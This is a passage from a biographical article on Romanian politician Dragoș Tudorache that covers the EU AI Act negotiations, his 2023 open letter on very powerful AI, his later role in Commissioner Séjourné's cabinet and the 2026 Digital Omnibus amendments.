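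According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the December deal kept binding duties but made them stricter for the most powerful models. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", also have to evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. Until official standards exist, these developers can rely on a code of practice to meet their legal duties, whereas the three governments had wanted codes to replace such duties.

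The Act separates the two levels by the amount of computing used to train a model. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in the upper level if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Developers can estimate this number before they release a model, which makes the test practical, but it only roughly indicates what the model can do. The Act therefore lets developers contest the classification and lets the Commission add models below the threshold to the upper level or change the threshold.

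### The letter on "very powerful AI"

On 17 April 2023, while the Parliament was still working on these rules, Tudorache and Benifei published an open letter with ten other MEPs who worked on the Act. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* gives the date. The letter committed only its 12 signatories, although its heading presents it as a call to action from the European Parliament (2023). The signatories came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR.

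A few weeks earlier the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, had called for a six-month halt to developing the most powerful AI. The MEPs wrote that they shared some of its concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", which they did not specify. They did not support the halt, but they agreed that AI needed much more political attention and warned that inaction could widen the gap between its development and "our ability to steer it".

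They promised rules for foundation models within the AI Act and asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on governing very powerful AI. They also urged AI laboratories to keep control of what they were building, and asked all countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint. The British government hosted the first such summit at Bletchley Park in England that November.

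The letter seems to be Tudorache's only public statement on extreme or existential risk before the final vote. It places him between the people who wanted a halt and those who dismissed the danger. He treated loss of control as a serious risk, but he did not mention human extinction, and the remedies he proposed were laws and diplomacy. His other speeches and interviews from these years dealt mostly with rights, competitiveness and the contest between democracies and authoritarian states. After the December deal he said the Act would ensure that large models "do not present systemic risks to the Union", but duties to assess and reduce such risks cannot guarantee that.

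### Industry and civil liberties groups

On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives, among them the heads of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, asked the EU to pull back the Parliament's proposals. They argued that innovative companies would move abroad, investors would withdraw from European AI, and a "critical productivity gap" with the United States would follow (Fortune (2023)).

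Tudorache told Reuters he was convinced the signatories had not read the text carefully and had reacted to "a few who have a vested interest in this topic". He said their suggestions were already in the draft. He had some reason to be irritated, since he had spent a year arguing for sandboxes, self-assessment and a seat for industry. But his reply did not address their main complaint, the cost of the new duties on foundation models. The governments of France, Germany and Italy raised much the same objection five months later, and he could not dismiss them as easily.

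Civil liberties groups attacked the proposal from the other side, mainly over facial recognition. The Commission had proposed to ban the police from identifying people in public places in real time, for instance by matching faces on a street camera against a database. The ban had three exceptions: searches for victims of crime, threats to life or of terrorism, and the pursuit of suspects in 32 categories of crime. Critics said a city that installed cameras for these exceptions could use them to watch everyone.

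The co-rapporteurs left this part of the bill unchanged in their April 2022 draft because they had not yet resolved it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation, objected that the ban remained "as limited as before". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, made the same complaint in *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*. It also criticised the new ban on predictive policing for covering forecasts about individuals but not about neighbourhoods.

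Tudorache answered two months later with amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 361 in his name, some of them duplicates. Several would have deleted the three exceptions, leaving a complete ban on live identification by police. This was a notable position for a former minister in charge of the police. In May 2023, some members of his own group, Renew, were still unhappy with the proposed bans, according to Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*.

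The Parliament nevertheless adopted the complete ban in June. It also voted to ban emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools.

The governments won much of this back in the trilogue. The final law again allows live identification for victims, terrorist threats and suspects of serious crime, though with tighter limits than the Commission had proposed. The list of crimes fell from 32 to 16, and police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The ban on emotion recognition now covers only workplaces and schools. Predictive policing is illegal only when it is based solely on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics, according to the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

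Three days after the deal, Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that digital rights groups and technology lobbyists were still dissatisfied. Tudorache said the law offered "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities. His claim is fair when the law is compared with the Commission's bill, but the police kept powers that his own amendments would have taken away.

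## Adviser in the European Commission since 2024

### Leaving the Parliament

The Parliament's final vote on the AI Act came three months before the European election of June 2024, in which Tudorache's party, REPER, won no seats. It is unclear whether he ran, because the short biographies of him do not mention a candidacy. Even before the vote, the press was linking him with a post in the Commission.

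### The AI Office post

The Commission was then setting up the AI Office, a weaker version of the central enforcement body he had argued for as co-rapporteur. Two weeks before the election, *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* (Kroet, 2024) named Tudorache as a possible head. Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, was also being mentioned for the post. EU officials did not expect a choice until after the summer because the commissioners first had to approve the reorganisation.

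Six days later, on 29 May, the Commission gave the job to Sioli, an EU official since 1997 (Kroet, 2024, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*). The Commission built the AI Office largely by reorganising its existing AI staff, whose work Sioli already directed. It was to have five units, two advisers and 140 people, about 80 of whom the Commission still had to recruit.

One of the five units deals with AI safety and oversees the evaluation and testing of general-purpose AI models, particularly those with systemic risk. On 13 June, Table.Media (2024) relayed a report by Contexte, a French policy news service, that Tudorache would lead it. As its head, he would have applied some of the rules he had just negotiated, but in a middle-management post of the same rank as those he had held in the Commission a decade earlier.

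The appointment did not happen. Four days after the Contexte story, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) listed the heads of the other four units and reported that the safety post was still vacant. An internal source expected no announcement before the summer. The post stayed empty for a year and a half, until December 2025, when it went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of digital policy experience (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). By then, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for four months while the unit meant to test those models had no permanent head.

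Neither Tudorache nor the Commission seems to have publicly explained why he did not take the post. It isn't clear whether the Commission ever offered him the job or whether Contexte's report was premature. He never led the unit, so it does not belong in a list of his posts.

### In Séjourné's cabinet

In late 2024, Tudorache joined the cabinet of Stéphane Séjourné, the European Commission's executive vice-president for prosperity and industrial strategy. That September, the hosts of a CSIS podcast had introduced him only as a former MEP. Tudorache had been a vice-president of Renew Europe under Séjourné, which probably helped him get the post, but neither man appears to have said how it came about.

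A commissioner's cabinet advises the commissioner on draft laws and passes political instructions to the career officials who write them and run programmes in large, separate departments. It also bargains with the other cabinets, because commissioners take major decisions collectively and each needs a view on the others' proposals. The heads of cabinet meet every week to settle what they can before the commissioners meet.

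Advisers like Tudorache can therefore influence a proposal at several points, but they have no vote on it. As cabinet members, they are required by the European Commission to publish information, including minutes, on their meetings with interest representatives.

Tudorache's full title is "Diplomatic Advisor, Economic Security and Tech Sovereignty", according to the European Commission's staff list at the end of August 2026. The first part of his brief is foreign and trade policy. He handles relations with the United States and China, dialogues with "trusted partners", free-trade negotiations, customs reform and EU enlargement. He also works on agreements to secure critical raw materials, such as lithium and rare earths, and on strategic projects to obtain them outside the EU.

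The economic security part is about reducing the EU's exposure to pressure from other countries. One tool is investment screening, in which governments examine foreign takeovers of companies such as chip manufacturers and can block those that threaten security. Tudorache also covers trade defence measures, such as extra duties on goods sold below their normal price, and the regulation banning products made with forced labour.

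He follows several other commissioners' work for Séjourné as well:

- Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of digital policy, including the AI Act
- Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, and the commissioners in her group
- Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner
- Andrius Kubilius, responsible for defence and space
- Magnus Brunner, whose field includes migration and border security, Tudorache's own in his earlier Commission career

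The industries assigned to him are cloud computing and AI, quantum technology, cybersecurity, chips, space and defence. He is also the cabinet's coordinator for Romania and Bulgaria.

Tudorache's job still involves AI, but mostly as an industry and a source of dependence on other countries. The AI Office and the national authorities are responsible for enforcing the AI Act, and a colleague in Séjourné's cabinet, Theresa-Sophie Stiegler, is responsible for simplifying EU laws. But the post suits his long-standing interest in AI's place in geopolitics.

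His own contribution to particular decisions is hard to identify, as it was when he was a Commission official. La Lettre's *Commission vice-president's team helps shape EU trade response to China* (November 2026) reported that Séjourné's office was contributing to policy on trade with China, which Šefčovič leads. Tudorache's list includes both China and Šefčovič's work, so he was probably involved, but it is not known how much he shaped the advice.

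The August list is the latest official confirmation of his post. Nothing since then indicates that he has left, so he probably still held it in early December 2026.

### His defence of the AI Act

Tudorache has discussed AI in public less often since he joined the cabinet. *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache* (2024), an episode of CSIS's AI Policy Podcast, came out before he joined, on 16 September, six weeks after the AI Act entered into force. CSIS lists its subjects as the Act's timetable, the balance between innovation and regulation, the future of the AI Office and AI's energy needs. The discussion of the AI Office lasted more than 17 minutes, but the list does not include his answers.

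The conversation with teenagers that Burcă published in May 2026 is a better guide to his views. Asked why AI needed rules, Tudorache began with recruitment. He said companies had used algorithms to hire faster, then found that the training data reflected old prejudices about sex, race and ethnicity, which the algorithms amplified. He argued that anyone who accepts that such risks are real has to decide whether companies will limit them voluntarily.

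He thought they would not, citing the voluntary code on terrorist propaganda, which in his view had still not made social media platforms do enough after ten years. He contrasted the EU's choice of binding law with the voluntary approach that he said the United States was promoting.

The example supports his case for legal duties, since a company can abandon a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. It is weaker evidence against codes themselves. The Act itself relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for formal standards to replace it, according to the European Parliament's research service. This code differs from the one for social media mainly in that developers who ignore it still have to obey the Act.

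He also argued that a law lets people challenge a bank, school or insurer that they think has used AI unfairly, and seek redress. He called this the fundamental benefit of the rules and believed it should make people feel safer in Europe than in the United States.

Tudorache himself raised the main objection to the Act, noting that many people still ask whether it makes Europe less competitive. He replied that carmakers continue to innovate despite strict rules on brakes, seat belts and emissions, as do aircraft and drug manufacturers under their own rules. People are willing to board a plane or drive at over 100 kilometres an hour, he argued, because they trust the rules that the makers had to follow.

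This is a good answer to the claim that regulation and innovation cannot coexist, but most critics of the Act argue more narrowly that its rules came too early or ask too much. Cars had been on the market for decades before governments required most of the safety features he mentioned, and by then regulators could study many years of accidents. The EU wrote much of the AI Act before the products it covers had stabilized, and had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through.

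The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that some see the EU's habit of regulating first as a virtue, though it could be a vice if it stifles European innovation and industry. But the American think tank also warned that deregulation could weaken democratic oversight, the EU's standing as a regulator and the technological independence that the EU wants. It advised combining effective rules with an ambitious industrial policy. Tudorache now works on industrial policy for the commissioner for industrial strategy.

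He was optimistic about AI itself. He told the teenagers, who were 16 or 17, that it was healthy to worry about which careers would survive but wrong to be afraid of AI. Earlier transformative technologies had destroyed some jobs and changed others, but in his view they had always created more opportunities than risks. He expected AI to do the same in health, manufacturing and space exploration. He said it would remain "a tool in your hands" however sophisticated it became.

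That view is much calmer than the open letter on very powerful AI that he signed in April 2023. The audience may account for much of the difference, since he was giving career advice to teenagers, and he did not say that he had changed his mind about the letter. But his reason for optimism, that earlier technologies turned out well, doesn't address the letter's concern that AI might become difficult to control.

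### The 2026 omnibus

When he gave the interview, the EU was already amending the law. The Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI (an omnibus is a single bill that amends several laws). Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament's vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The original Act had received about a hundred more votes in favour.

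The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Without it, most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August.

The biggest change is the postponement of those rules. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026), stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that assesses borrowers or job applicants, now have to comply from 2 December 2027. That is 16 months later than before. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

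The main practical reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, a bank has to work out for itself how to show that the data behind its lending software are representative enough. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. According to the Parliament's research service, they missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Carmakers, in Tudorache's comparison, can look up how to test a brake, but most developers of high-risk AI do not yet have an equivalent.

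The omnibus also tightened one part of the Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people without their consent and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. Otherwise, it lightened the burden on companies. Machinery makers no longer face overlapping safety rules, and some exemptions for small firms now extend to slightly larger ones. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) also listed changes to the rules on staff training in AI, the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, and the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities.

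Some of this is close to what Tudorache wanted in 2022, when he was trying to keep harmless industrial AI out of the law. But one of his priorities, regulatory sandboxes, was delayed. Member states now have until August 2027 to open them, a year later than the original Act required.

Critics attacked the omnibus from opposite sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, giving Brussels more time without fixing the problem. In *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire*, Stan (2026) wrote that Siemens had helped roll back the Act. Weeks later the EU made the company's chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe, its AI envoy, which critics saw as handing influence to industry lobbyists. In 2023, Tudorache had dismissed objections from the head of Siemens and other executives.

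The delay affects Tudorache's example of the bank loan. The Act's requirements for such systems did not yet apply when he gave the example in May 2026. Less than two weeks before Burcă published the conversation, the negotiators had agreed to postpone them. EU data protection law already gave customers some rights against automated decisions, but the guarantees he described about training data will not bind banks and their suppliers until the end of 2027.

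He did not mention the omnibus in that conversation, and he has made no known public comment on it. His silence is weak evidence of his opinion, because a cabinet adviser would not normally criticise a Commission proposal in public.
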